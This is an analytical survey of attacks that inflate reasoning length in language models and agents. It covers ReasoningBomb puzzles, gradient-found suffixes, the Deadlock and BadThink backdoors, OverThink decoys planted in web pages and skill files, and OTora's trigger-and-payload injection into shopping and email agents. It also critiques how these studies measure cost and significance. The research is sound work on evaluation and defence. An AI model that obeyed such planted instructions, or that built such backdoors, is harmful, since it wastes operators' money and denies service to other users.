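| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 861 → 5,219 (94.7% → 91%) | 1,633 → 9,477 (94% → 92%) | 4,667 → 12,819 (94% → 90%) |

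The largest increase, 8.3×, was for o1 on MathQA. On the AIME problems, which need long reasoning anyway, the increase was about threefold. Accuracy fell by two to five points in every case. The phrases made reasoning at least 1.2 times as long on 81% to 90% of questions, but 1.2 is a low threshold. Asking the models to think step by step made their reasoning up to 1.9 times as long. The phrases found by the search had a much larger effect, but they exploited the same tendency to reason longer when asked.

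In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for a whole prompt instead, and try to overload the service. Replacing one word can change a response completely, so an attacker cannot improve a prompt gradually by editing its text. Inside a language model, however, each token corresponds to an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by small amounts. A prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each would have more than 400,000 numbers to adjust, far too many for trial and error.

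ThinkTrap adjusts a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into a full set of embeddings. A program replaces each embedding with the nearest real token from a substitute model's vocabulary. The attacker sends the resulting text to the target and uses the length of the output to choose the next adjustment, so the search needs no gradients. Because it scores only length, it does not check whether the answer stays correct or distinguish a difficult task from text that makes a model ramble.

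Li and colleagues tested the finished prompts on their own server with 16 Ascend processors. At five requests per minute, half of a typical limit for commercial services, response times rose by up to a factor of 100, throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal, and the service sometimes failed completely. Memory use partly explains why so few requests were enough. While a model writes a response, it stores intermediate results for every token so far, so several very long responses at once can fill the memory that other users need. The ReasoningBomb simulation ran one request at a time, so it doesn't include this effect.

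### A suffix found with gradients

An attacker who has a copy of the model can use its internals to find inputs that delay the end of its reasoning. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, add ten tokens to the end of a question and use the model's gradients to choose them. At each of 1,000 steps per question, the program uses the gradients to find replacement tokens likely to bring the model closer to the attacker's goal, then keeps the best one it finds.

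The goal is a loss, a number that the search tries to make as small as possible, with three parts:

loss = imitation + 50 × hesitation + termination.

The imitation part is small when the model is likely to reproduce a long response, of up to 3,000 tokens, that the attacker prepared in advance. Most words in such a response are predictable from the preceding words alone, so this part counts only the 1% of tokens that depend most on the prompt. The hesitation part is small when the model is likely to write words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Maybe". The program finds these words by counting which tokens most often begin sentences in the prepared responses. The termination part adds up the probabilities that the model ends its reasoning or its answer at each position.

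Si and colleagues tested two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. They used 50 questions from each of two sets of school mathematics problems.

| Model and questions | Reasoning tokens | Whole response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 574 → 1,914 | 839 → 2,074 | 70% → 92% |
| Llama, Orca | 344 → 1,575 | 603 → 1,743 | 82% → 80% |
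| Qwen, GSM8K | 169 → 1,531 | 479 → 1,724 | 82% → 88% |
| Qwen, Orca | 379 → 1,459 | 626 → 1,624 | 86% → 88% |

Reasoning became three to nine times as long, but the visible answers became shorter, so the whole response grew to only 2.5 to 3.6 times its original length. Since the user pays for both, the growth of the whole response is closer to the real increase in cost. Accuracy rose in three of the four cases. A model that normally uses 169 tokens on a problem may benefit from being made to think again, so some of the extra reasoning may have been useful.

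On the Llama model, the imitation part alone lengthened reasoning on GSM8K from 574 tokens to 1,100. Adding the termination part brought it to 1,447, and then the hesitation part brought it to 1,914.

The suffixes transferred poorly to other models. Those tuned on the Qwen model added between 224 and 577 reasoning tokens on o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Those tuned on the Llama model added about 200 on the two OpenAI models and slightly shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Si and colleagues suspect the Llama suffixes failed on those two because both models split text into tokens the way Qwen does, not the way Llama does. The suffixes are also strings of unrelated tokens, which a perplexity filter would probably detect.

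The same experiments included CatAttack, a 2025 method that adds an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem, such as a remark about how much cats sleep. It is mainly meant to cause wrong answers, which makes it an attack on integrity. In these experiments, accuracy moved by only two points at most in the main comparison, and reasoning became at most 1.5 times as long. On the Orca problems, the Qwen model used 531 reasoning tokens with the sentence about cats and 532 with ten random tokens, so the sentence's meaning may not have caused the extra length. Liu and colleagues measured 4,559 reasoning tokens for CatAttack in their tests of ReasoningBomb, but without a count for the same problems minus the extra sentences, it is unclear how many tokens the sentences added.

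### Deadlock and BadThink: attacks hidden in the model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, extend the idea of hesitation by training a single embedding that goes in front of the question. They train it to maximize the chance that the model follows each finished sentence with a word such as "Wait" or "But". Just 20 mathematics problems, with 100 sample solutions to each, were enough to train an embedding that worked on new questions.

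However, someone using a chat window or an ordinary interface can send only text, not an embedding. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained embedding with that of the nearest real token, the attack stopped working. They tried adding random noise during training so that the embedding would tolerate small changes, moving it to a real token every few hundred steps, and measuring distance in other ways, but none of this helped. The attack worked only within a small region around the trained embedding, and no real token was close enough.

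The solution is a backdoor, a hidden change to a model that has no effect until a trigger appears in the input. The attacker overwrites the embedding of a rare token with the trained one, then publishes the altered model, perhaps as an improved version of a popular one. Once a company installs it, anyone who includes the rare token in a message can set off the loop.

With the trigger, all four tested models reached the 4,000-token limit on every question in three problem sets. Without it, they averaged between 525 and 1,631 tokens. Instructions to be concise made no difference, and the attack remained almost as reliable with a limit of 20,000 tokens. But a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never gives its answer, so Deadlock lengthens the output without preserving the answer.

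The backdoor is hard to find with ordinary tests because the change affects only one token. Accuracy on questions without the trigger varied by as much as ten points, but the test sets had 50 questions or fewer and did not contain the altered token, so most of the variation is probably chance. The accuracy figures for the ten-token suffixes come from samples of the same size, so chance may affect them too.

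In *BadThink*, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ReasoningBomb) plant a short trigger during training. When the trigger was present, the backdoored model often wrote more than 10,000 reasoning tokens on the math problems used to compare the attack with OverThink. The length varied widely between runs, which suggests that the model often still stopped by itself, unlike one caught in Deadlock's loop. The comparison did not measure whether the answers were right.

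### Setting a task or postponing the end

These attacks differ in whether they give the model something to work on or only make it less likely to stop.

| Attack | What makes the reasoning longer | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | A puzzle to solve, sometimes an impossible one | There may be no correct answer |
| POT | A request to examine the user's own question further | Usually preserved, with a small loss of accuracy |
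| ThinkTrap | Any text that produces a long output | Not part of the goal |
| Si and colleagues' suffix | More hesitation and a postponed end | Usually preserved, sometimes improved |
| CatAttack | An irrelevant sentence, with little extra length | The attack aims to make it wrong |
| Deadlock | Hesitation after every sentence | Lost when the model reaches the limit |
| BadThink | A learned reaction to a trigger | Not measured in the comparison with OverThink |

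Attacks that use puzzles or requests for care seem to transfer better between models. Liu and colleagues trained ReasoningBomb against a single open model, and its puzzles drew long responses from all eight reasoning models in their tests. POT's phrases, scored on DeepSeek-R1, worked on models from three other companies. The ten-token suffixes lost most of their effect on other models, and Deadlock cannot work unless the victim installs the altered model. The first kind probably transfers better because any capable reasoning model will recognise a puzzle or a request for care, whereas the tokens that delay the end of one model's response depend on its particular weights.

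A task usually ends when the model solves it or gives up. Deadlock's loop has no such end, so the amount of compute each triggered request uses depends on the operator's output limit.

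## What the attacks measure and why their numbers are hard to compare

The headline figures for these attacks measure different things, so they don't show which attack does the most damage. OverThink's 46× compares reasoning tokens with and without a decoy. The 2.8× for encoded characters compares whole responses, including the visible answer. The genetic search's 26.1× compares the longest single response before the search with the longest after it. ReasoningBomb's 287× divides the length of the response by the length of the attacker's prompt.

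### Why one decoy scores both 46× and 13×

The inflation factor rises when an attack adds tokens, but it is also higher for questions that normally need little reasoning. The table shows o1's averages when Kumar and colleagues placed the same decoy beside two sets of questions. The costs apply the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, to o1's token counts, so they don't show how Astra would react to the decoy.

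| Average per question | SQuAD | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 160 → 7,440 | 570 → 7,150 |
| Inflation factor | 46× | 13× |
| Added reasoning tokens | 7,280 | 6,580 |
| Cost of the added reasoning | 36 cents | 33 cents |
| Cost of the whole call | 1.1 → 37.9 cents | 10.5 → 43.7 cents |
| Increase in the whole cost | 34× | 4.2× |

The decoy added about 90% as many tokens on FreshQA as on SQuAD, and the added reasoning cost only 3.5 cents less. The total cost rose by only 4.2× on FreshQA because each question comes with a Wikipedia article of about 7,000 tokens, which costs roughly 7 cents to read with or without a decoy.

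Gu and colleagues give a similar example from image recognition. An attack called DeepSloth raised the response time of a system split between a device and the cloud to about 11 milliseconds on each of two sets of images. The normal times were 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds, so the increase was 22-fold on the first set and 1.5-fold on the second. They recommend that researchers report the baseline and the absolute change along with any ratio.

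A small baseline also makes the factor sensitive to small errors. Kumar and colleagues give GPT-5's normal reasoning on FreshQA as 640 tokens in a table and 560 in the text, a difference that would cost less than half a cent at Astra's price. Their strongest decoy raised the count to 15,500 tokens, which is 24 times the higher baseline and 28 times the lower one. They report the larger factor.

### Which tokens to count

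Absolute token counts avoid the problem of small baselines, but they include tokens the question would have needed without an attack, and they vary widely between models. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the actual costs of eight models without any attack. On one competition problem, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, and both answered correctly. Gemini used 25 times as many reasoning tokens but cost only 2.5 times as much, because its price per token was lower.

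Counting only reasoning tokens can also miss much of the extra work. This table shows how OverThink's poisoned skill files affected three coding agents.

| Agent | Reasoning tokens | Other output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 186 → 795 (4.3×) | 2,657 → 9,929 |
| Claude Code | 225 → 622 (2.8×) | 2,495 → 10,545 |
| OpenCode | 722 → 9,175 (12.7×) | 182 → 389 |

OpenCode was by far the most vulnerable if only reasoning tokens are counted. But if reasoning and output tokens are counted together, the attack added about 7,900 tokens for Codex, 8,400 for Claude Code and 8,700 for OpenCode. (If the output counts for Codex and Claude Code already include reasoning, their increases were about 7,300 and 8,100.) Codex and Claude Code apparently did most of the extra work in visible output, such as scripts, while OpenCode did it in its reasoning. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is more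 robust on average, partly because a poisoned README raised its reasoning only 1.4-fold, but the same README raised its other output from 2,495 tokens to 6,464.

ReasoningBomb's output-to-input ratio suits attacks in which the attacker types the whole prompt, but it depends heavily on the model. With the shortest puzzles, Liu and colleagues found ratios from 39× to 640×. The ratio is less useful when the attacker plants a decoy in a web page. Under OverThink, o1 processed about 7,600 input tokens per FreshQA question and generated about 7,200, a ratio of 0.95. The ratio rises to about 22 if only the roughly 330 tokens the attacker planted count as input.

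### Delay and money

Latency, the time a user waits, is closer to what people notice than a token count. But it also depends on the hardware, the number of other users and how the server groups requests, so latencies measured in different laboratories are not directly comparable. Latency also isn't strictly proportional to response length. The encoded characters that made o3's responses 2.8 times as long made them take only 2.1 times as long. An average can look acceptable even when a few users wait for minutes. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the median wait together with the 95th and 99th percentiles, the waits that only the slowest 5% and 1% of requests exceed.

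Researchers can compare attacks on different models by their monetary cost, but the figures soon go out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, claims better results with fewer output tokens than before, so both the price and the number of tokens can change with a new release. Listed prices are also a poor guide to the total cost. Across nine sets of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash cost 22% more to run than GPT-5.2, although its listed price was 78% lower.

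The victim's costs also exclude what the attacker spent. Gu and colleagues found that most papers report only the victim's costs. They want researchers to separate the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each delivery, and to count failed attempts. Attackers' costs can differ widely. POT's search may test 1,500 phrases, each requiring a full response from a reasoning model, while a hand-written decoy placed on a page costs almost nothing and can affect every application that later reads that page.

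### Whether the answer survived

Most of the studies check whether an attack preserves answers by comparing accuracy before and after it. This can miss changes to individual answers. If an attack makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed. POT's score avoids this problem by checking whether each answer stayed the same.

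Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in what a reply covers. Kumar and colleagues compared replies to their altered pictures with replies to the originals using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. The scores were 0.82 or 0.83, which indicates that the replies changed but not whether a user would mind.

OverThink's contextual correctness metric gives half a point to a reply that mixes an answer to the user's question with decoy material. A score of 80% could therefore mean that two in five replies were mixed or that one in five contained only decoy material. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% with the decoy that lengthened its reasoning most, by 23.3×, and 100% with a weaker decoy that lengthened it by 11.4×. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden might prefer the weaker decoy.

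A detection rate applies only to the detector tested. For example, the detector that missed most ReasoningBomb attacks had been instructed to treat puzzles as normal. Detection rates also mean little without the rate of false alarms. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary requests will raise about 11 false alarms for every attack it catches. An operator who blocked every flagged request would mostly block ordinary users.

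### How much the same question varies

A reasoning model given the same problem twice rarely uses the same number of tokens. Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied 2+3) ran 60 competition problems six times each on three models. On average, the longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case 9.7 times as many. These runs involved no attack, so in a study that runs each question only once, ordinary variation could look like a successful attack.

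The size of the variation depends on the model. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, was 0.38 for GPT-5 Mini, 0.24 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper gives 0.29 overall. The 95% margin of error for an average of n runs is roughly

margin = 1.96 × coefficient of variation / √n.

When the standard deviation is 0.29 times the mean, the average of six runs of one question is accurate to within about 23%, and getting within 10% takes about 32 runs. An inflation factor is the ratio of two noisy averages, so getting it within 10% takes about 65 runs with the attack and 65 without.

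Decoys can make the variation much larger. Under OverThink, the spread of o1-mini's token counts was almost as large as their average, which means a coefficient of variation of nearly 1 if the spread is a standard deviation. In that case, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 19%, and a 10% margin requires about 370. With five questions, the margin is at least 86%. Five questions are therefore enough to show that a decoy increases reasoning tenfold, but not to show which of two effective decoys increases it more.

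To detect a 20% difference between two attacks' true averages four times out of five, researchers would need about 35 questions per attack if the coefficient of variation is 0.3, and about 400 if it is 1. Running the same questions under both attacks can reduce these numbers.

Repeated runs cannot replace new questions, so running 20 questions five times each still shows what happens on only 20 questions. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of how developers' settings affect the cost of reasoning, uses repeated calls to measure how a model behaves on one problem and does not count them as additional problems. Gu and colleagues recommend the same rule for attacks.

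A few extreme runs can also distort an average. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning generated 870,000 output tokens on a benchmark where the reasoning version generated 48,000. The study excluded this pair from its totals as a probable malfunction. A runaway response like this among the attacked questions would make a weak attack look strong, and one in the baseline could hide a strong attack. Reporting the median as well as the average would reveal either problem.

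### Attacks do best in their own setting

Kumar and colleagues also planted rival attacks in the documents that o1 read when answering FreshQA questions. One was text improved with TextGrad, which revises text using a language model's written feedback.

| Planted text | Reasoning tokens | Printed factor | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 1× | 100% | 100% |
| ReasoningBomb | 1,100 | 1.12× | 80% | 50% |
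| CatAttack | 1,610 | 1.2× | 80% | 50% |
| TextGrad | 590 | 0.63× | 60% | 100% |
| OverThink | 13,500 | 14.6× | 100% | 100% |

The printed factor for CatAttack does not match its token count, which gives about 1.75×. The sample may also have been only five questions, although the paper describes 50 for comparisons of this kind. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 20%, as it would be with five questions, and OverThink's 13,500 tokens match the result of its earlier five-question test. OverThink's lead is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the other three could easily be.

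ReasoningBomb probably did badly here because its puzzles are meant to be the user's whole question. When they appear in a retrieved article, the model can skip them, and they lack the instruction and pretext that OverThink adds. Ranking the attacks by tokens is also unfair to CatAttack, which was not built to increase token use.

Liu and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they tested both attacks as prompts, with ReasoningBomb drawing responses more than twice as long as those OverThink drew. In their test, DeepSeek-R1's full responses to OverThink were about a third as long as the reasoning alone that Kumar and colleagues measured when the decoy came with a Wikipedia article. A fair ranking would require testing every attack both as a prompt and in a retrieved document, on the same models and questions, with equal effort spent tuning each.

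### When extra tokens become a failure of service

A long response costs money, but it does not necessarily stop a service from working. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for when a delay does. Let T be the normal time for a whole reply, f the share of that time spent on reasoning, and A the factor by which the attack lengthens the reasoning stage. If the stages run one after another, the whole reply takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. It misses a deadline D when

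A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f.

Suppose two applications normally reply in ten seconds and time out after 60. The first spends half its time on reasoning, so it fails if reasoning takes more than 11 times as long, and a 13-fold increase would make it time out. The second spends a tenth of its time on reasoning and the rest on searches and tools, so its threshold is 51 and it can withstand a 46-fold increase. Both fail when an attack adds more than 50 seconds, the gap between the normal reply time and the deadline. Questions that need little reasoning tend to produce the highest inflation factors, but reasoning also tends to be a small share of their total response time, so those factors can exaggerate the danger.

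A cap on output limits the damage to each response. GPT-6 Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens, which would cost $6.40 at the price above. An attack that always reached this cap would have an inflation factor of 800 on a question that normally takes 160 tokens and 225 on one that takes 570. Gu and colleagues point out that such a factor depends as much on the operator's cap as on the attack.

Token caps can also cut off a long response before the model finishes its answer. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study in which one language model questions another, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent between 30,000 and 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call, without being attacked. It then ran out of its 64,000-token allowance before finishing the visible answer. Raising the cap did not help, because the model reasoned for longer. If a model already uses 60,000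 of its 64,000 tokens, an attack with an inflation factor below 1.1 could prevent it from finishing its answer.

The delay on a shared server also depends on how busy the server is. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time from request to reply is s / (1 − ρ), where s is the average processing time and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. Raising ρ from 50% to 55% increases the average time from 2 to about 2.2 times s, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20 times s. Gu and colleagues cite GateDrain, an attack on image recognition that made devices send 2.16 times as many requests to a shared cloud model. Near full capacity, the extra requests multiplied other users' 99th-percentile wait by 2.3 to 12.8, depending on when requests arrived.

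Unlike this queue and the ReasoningBomb simulation, real language-model servers process many requests together, so memory use can matter more than output length. In an attack called Fill and Squeeze, longer outputs alone did less harm than requests chosen to fill the server's shared memory and disrupt its scheduling. Those requests made the first token of a reply take 20 to 280 times as long to arrive.

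The final consequence depends on how the operator handles late replies. An application might show an error, switch to a cheaper model or try again. Trying again can double the bill if the poisoned page is still in the context. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on a chain of models. With the operator's safeguards in place, the system could either slow from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or keep running by discarding 96.7% of its data.

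Capturing these effects requires measuring how many useful requests a service completes and how long other users wait. ThinkTrap measured response times and throughput on its own server, but nearly all the other studies count tokens for a single response. For an agent, even an exact count for one response leaves out the rest of the trajectory, which OTora measured.

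## OTora: the same puzzles tested inside multi-step agents

OTora, an attack that Li and colleagues released in May 2026, tries to slow down an agent's whole task while still letting the agent finish it correctly. Li and colleagues argue that a shopping agent that needs several minutes to put an item in a basket is effectively broken, even if it picks the right item. They say earlier overthinking and sink-task attacks lengthen the reasoning within a single decision step, and they designed OTora to lengthen the later steps too.

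Two other teams describe OverThink in the same way. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call it a single-turn attack, so it cannot make the model write more than the limit for one response. If that limit is M tokens, an attack that acts on n steps can make the model write up to nM tokens. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) likewise write that OverThink and ReasoningBomb amplify the work within one response. All three teams say this as background to their own attacks, not as a finding.

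The limit on a single response does matter, as Zhou and colleagues' own attack shows. It uses a malicious tool that returns its result only after the agent has called it several times and written out a long list each time. Each response was limited to 16,384 tokens, but Llama-3.3-70B wrote an average of 81,830 tokens per query across several responses, up from 260. The attack contains no puzzle, so it does not show whether a puzzle can have a lasting effect.

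### Luring the agent to the attacker's page

OTora works in two stages because a long puzzle is hard to deliver through the places where an attacker can usually plant text. Agents often shorten or summarise a cluttered shopping page before the model reads it, and applications limit the length of instructions. A short string is more likely to reach the model intact. In the first stage, the attacker therefore plants only a short trigger, either in a page or email that the agent will read or in the instructions that the application's software passes to the model. The trigger leads the agent to open another page, which the attacker controls and can keep short and uncluttered. In the second stage, that page delivers the payload, the text meant to cause long reasoning.

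A program finds the trigger by trial and error. It searches the agent's response for places where the text is already close to a request to open the attacker's page, picks the three most promising, and changes the trigger to make the request more likely there. It can also reword the request to match how the model normally writes.

When the attacker had access to the model's gradients, a trigger planted in the material the agent read worked on LLaMA-3.1-70B in 95% of shopping tasks. This is probably the top of a range, since the full method succeeded in 74%, 82% and 90% of cases in three smaller experiments on LLaMA's shopping tasks. When the attacker could only query GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded 58% of the time against the shopping agent and 44% against the operating-system agent.

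The agent also needs a tool that can open outside pages. The shopping site in these tests originally allowed only searching and clicking, and a real shopping agent limited to those two actions could not follow the trigger.

### A puzzle and a standing instruction

The payload has two parts. The first is a local sink task, a demanding problem for the agent to solve at the step where it reads the page. The second, which Li and colleagues call a persistent policy, is an instruction about how to reason from then on. They tie both to the agent's job, for example a comparison of products, so that the extra work seems relevant.

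The agent carries its history forward, so the standing instruction is still present at every later step. The puzzle stays in the history too, but it requires no more work once the agent has solved it.

To find a good payload, the attacker runs a search much like OverThink's, but scores each variant on a complete run of the agent:

score = average inflation + fidelity + stability.

If the agent reads the payload at step τ and finishes at step T, the average inflation is

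(R_τ + R_{τ+1} + … + R_T) / (T − τ + 1),

where R_t is the inflation factor at step t. Fidelity measures whether the agent still completed the task correctly. Stability is minus the variance of the average inflation between runs with different random seeds, so a payload with erratic results loses points.

The three parts have equal weights but very different ranges. If fidelity is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, a payload with an average inflation of 10 and a wrong result scores 10 before variance is subtracted, while one with an average inflation of 8 and a correct result scores only 9. Variance can affect the score much more than fidelity does. Three runs with average inflations of 7, 10 and 13 have a variance of 6, which cancels more than half of their mean. The scoring therefore strongly favors payloads that work every time.

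An experiment with LLaMA on shopping tasks is consistent with this. With inflation alone as the score, the payload took effect in 52% of runs. Adding fidelity raised this to 74%, and adding stability raised it to 92%. The corresponding inflation factors were 9.8×, 8.9× and 10.8×. The last figure may be an error, because the paper's main results give 9.7× for the same payload on the same tasks and 10.8× for the operating-system agent.

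### The shopping, email and operating-system agents

Li and colleagues used 50 tasks per setting. The shopping tasks come from *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated shop built from 1.18 million Amazon products. The agent receives a request, such as for waterproof black-and-blue trainers under $90, and has to search, open product pages, choose options and buy. Human experts visited an average of 11.3 pages per task, while a trained agent visited fewer than five.

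For the email and operating-system agents, Li and colleagues adapted *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It is less suited to studying lasting effects, because each test starts just after the agent has fetched something with one tool, such as an email or a product review, and covers only the next action or two. Zhan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Unless Li and colleagues made the tasks longer, a standing instruction would have had few later steps to affect. The benchmark also has only 17 user requests, so the 50 email tasks and 50 operating-system tasks must have reused some or added new ones.

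The shopping tasks are the better test, but they too seem to have been easier than the originals. Without an attack, LLaMA-3.1-70B completed 95% of them correctly, while Yao and colleagues' human experts completed 59.6% of the original tasks. Yao and colleagues required the purchase to match every requested feature, option and price limit, whereas Li and colleagues checked whether the agent's final action selected the expected item.

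### How the payloads compared

For comparison, Li and colleagues rebuilt four kinds of OverThink decoy and served each one from the attacker's page after the same trigger. The generic and context-specific decoys each had a fixed and an optimised version. This table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-70B in the shopping task. The hit rate is the share of runs in which the payload took effect once the agent had opened the page.

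| Payload | Time per task | Inflation factor | Hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 s | 1.0× | – | 95% |
| Generic decoy, fixed | 265 s | 7.8× | 74% | 95.1% |
| Context-specific decoy, fixed | 235 s | 6.9× | 86% | 95.6% |
| Generic decoy, optimised | 315 s | 10.2× | 60% | 94.7% |
| Context-specific decoy, optimised | 260 s | 7.6× | 93% | 96.0% |
| Persistent payload | 325 s | 9.7× | 92% | 96.1% |

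Even an ordinary decoy stretched a half-minute task to four or five minutes. The optimised generic decoy produced slightly more text than the persistent payload but took effect much less often. The optimised context-specific decoy was as reliable as the persistent payload but produced less text. The persistent payload's advantage is that it came close to the best result for both reliability and amount of text.

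The pattern was the same on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-OSS-120B and with the other two agents. In all nine combinations of model and agent, the optimised generic decoy had the highest inflation factor and the optimised context-specific decoy had the highest hit rate. The persistent payload's inflation factor was 12% to 28% higher than the optimised context-specific decoy's. Generic decoys also led to more text than context-specific ones throughout, whereas Kumar and colleagues found the reverse on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

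The benefit of the persistent payload's reliability depends on which runs the inflation factor covers. If it covers only runs in which the payload took effect, and the other runs showed no inflation, the average over all runs would be about 9.0× for the persistent payload and 6.5× for the optimised generic decoy. If it already includes the failures, the generic decoy must have reached about 16× when it worked, compared with 10.5× for the persistent payload. The hit rate is also somewhat unclear, because the paper reports a rate of 95% for runs without an attack, which had no payload.

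The comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo is even less certain. The paper gives inflation factors for its shopping tasks both with the main results and in an appendix on the resources the search uses.

| Payload | Main results | Cost appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Generic decoy, fixed | 4.0× | 2.1× |
| Context-specific decoy, fixed | 3.3× | 2.8× |
| Generic decoy, optimised | 5.4× | 3.6× |
| Context-specific decoy, optimised | 4.4× | 3.4× |
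| Persistent payload | 5.1× | 5.2× |

The main results and the appendix roughly agree only on the figures for the persistent payload. The payload ranks second in the main results, while in the appendix its inflation factor is 44% higher than the best decoy's. The figures may come from different runs or settings, but a reader who saw only the appendix would think the payload adds far more than the main results suggest.

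### Whether the slowdown outlasted the puzzle

Li and colleagues write that the persistent payload spreads the extra reasoning over several steps. They do not report token counts for individual steps, and an average inflation factor cannot show whether the extra tokens fall in one step or several. For example, an agent might take four steps from the payload onwards, each of which would normally use 100 tokens. A puzzle that raises the first step to 3,600 tokens and leaves the others unchanged gives inflation factors of 36, 1, 1 and 1, which average 9.75. A standing instruction that raises every step to 975 tokens gives the same average.

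The most direct test of the standing instruction's effect would be to remove it, keep the puzzle, and count the tokens at each step. The closest comparison is the optimised context-specific decoy, which had a similar hit rate and no standing instruction. On LLaMA's shopping tasks, the decoy added 6.6 times the normal number of tokens and the persistent payload added 8.7 times. If the persistent payload's puzzle added as many tokens as the decoy did, the standing instruction caused about a quarter of the increase. This is a rough estimate because the two payloads contained different puzzles, and nobody measured how the decoy's effect was spread over the steps.

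The persistent payload caused the longest delay in all nine combinations, by 10 to 15 seconds, although the optimised generic decoy always produced more text. Extra steps could explain this, since each adds a model call and perhaps a wait for a tool, but this is a guess without a count of steps. Yu and colleagues do count tool calls for their own attack, which makes an agent keep checking whether a background process has finished. In one task, the number of calls rose from five to 200 in all three repetitions, so the effect extended over many steps.

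### Visible text and older models

OTora's inflation factors count only the thoughts and actions that the agent writes out, not any hidden reasoning. This omission can affect only the results for GPT-OSS-120B, the one tested model that was trained to reason before it answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V2 are conventional language models that write a thought before each action because they are prompted to. Li and colleagues repeated the test of the persistent payload on Qwen-2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V2 and found inflation factors between 8.6× and 10.1×.

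The results show that puzzles can slow agents built on conventional models. It is uncertain how much they would slow an agent built on a current reasoning model, since much of that agent's extra work might be in text that OTora does not count. Even for the older models, the extra text that OTora counts does not explain the whole delay. In the shopping task, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 5.1 times as much under the persistent payload but took 9.4 times as long.

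Accuracy hardly changed in any setting, but 50 tasks are too few to detect a small loss. For LLaMA's shopping tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 99% without the attack and from 88% to 99.5% with it, so a real drop of several points could have gone unnoticed. The reported accuracies of 95% and 96.1% must also come from repeated runs or a different number of tasks, because one run of each of 50 tasks can only give a multiple of 2%.

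### Tuning the attack to each task

By default, Li and colleagues optimised a new trigger and payload for each task. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the payload search took 25 rounds with 12 candidates per round and three runs per candidate, or 900 complete runs of the agent. These runs used 18.9 million tokens and cost about $9 to $28 at the prices quoted in the paper. The trigger search added almost $10.

Even after this tuning, the attack works only if both stages succeed. For LLaMA on shopping tasks, multiplying the trigger's 95% success rate by the payload's 92% hit rate gives a combined rate of 87%. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 48%.

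When Li and colleagues tuned the trigger on one shopping task and used it on 50 others, the overall success rate fell from 87% to 31% on LLaMA and from 48% to 19% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Successful attacks on LLaMA still had an average inflation factor of 7.6×. Success rates were similar when the attack was moved to a different kind of agent on the same model, at 29% for the email agent and 24% for the operating system agent.

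Kumar and colleagues criticise OTora for relying on repeated optimisation against a live agent, and the computing required supports their criticism. An attacker who runs an agent 900 times to delay one purchase by five minutes has used far more computing than the victim. The attack is worthwhile only if many agents later open the same page, and at the success rates for reused triggers, most would not.

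## Why a puzzle slows one step and not the whole interaction

Li and colleagues gave OTora a standing instruction because they expected a puzzle alone to slow only the step at which the agent reads it. They did not test that expectation, but there is a reasonable argument for it, which depends on four claims:

- A puzzle is a finite job that ends when the model solves it or gives up.
- The limit on output tokens caps the reasoning in any single response.
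- A finished puzzle gives the model no reason to think for longer at later steps.
- A puzzle does not add steps to the task.

If all four claims are true, the extra reasoning occurs in one decision step and the others proceed as usual. The argument works fairly well for reasoning tokens, though every claim has exceptions. It works less well for cost, because the operator may pay for the model to process its long reasoning again at every later step.

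### One puzzle in a short task and a long one

Suppose an agent normally uses 300 reasoning tokens at each step, and at step 4 it reads a page with a puzzle that takes 9,000 tokens to solve. That step uses 9,300 tokens, 31 times as many as usual. The effect on the whole task depends on how many steps the task has. The table compares the puzzle with a standing instruction that makes the model reason five times as long at every step from step 4 on.

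| Total reasoning tokens | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Puzzle at step 4 | 12,000 (4.0×) | 24,000 (1.6×) |
| Standing instruction from step 4 | 11,400 (3.8×) | 71,400 (4.8×) |

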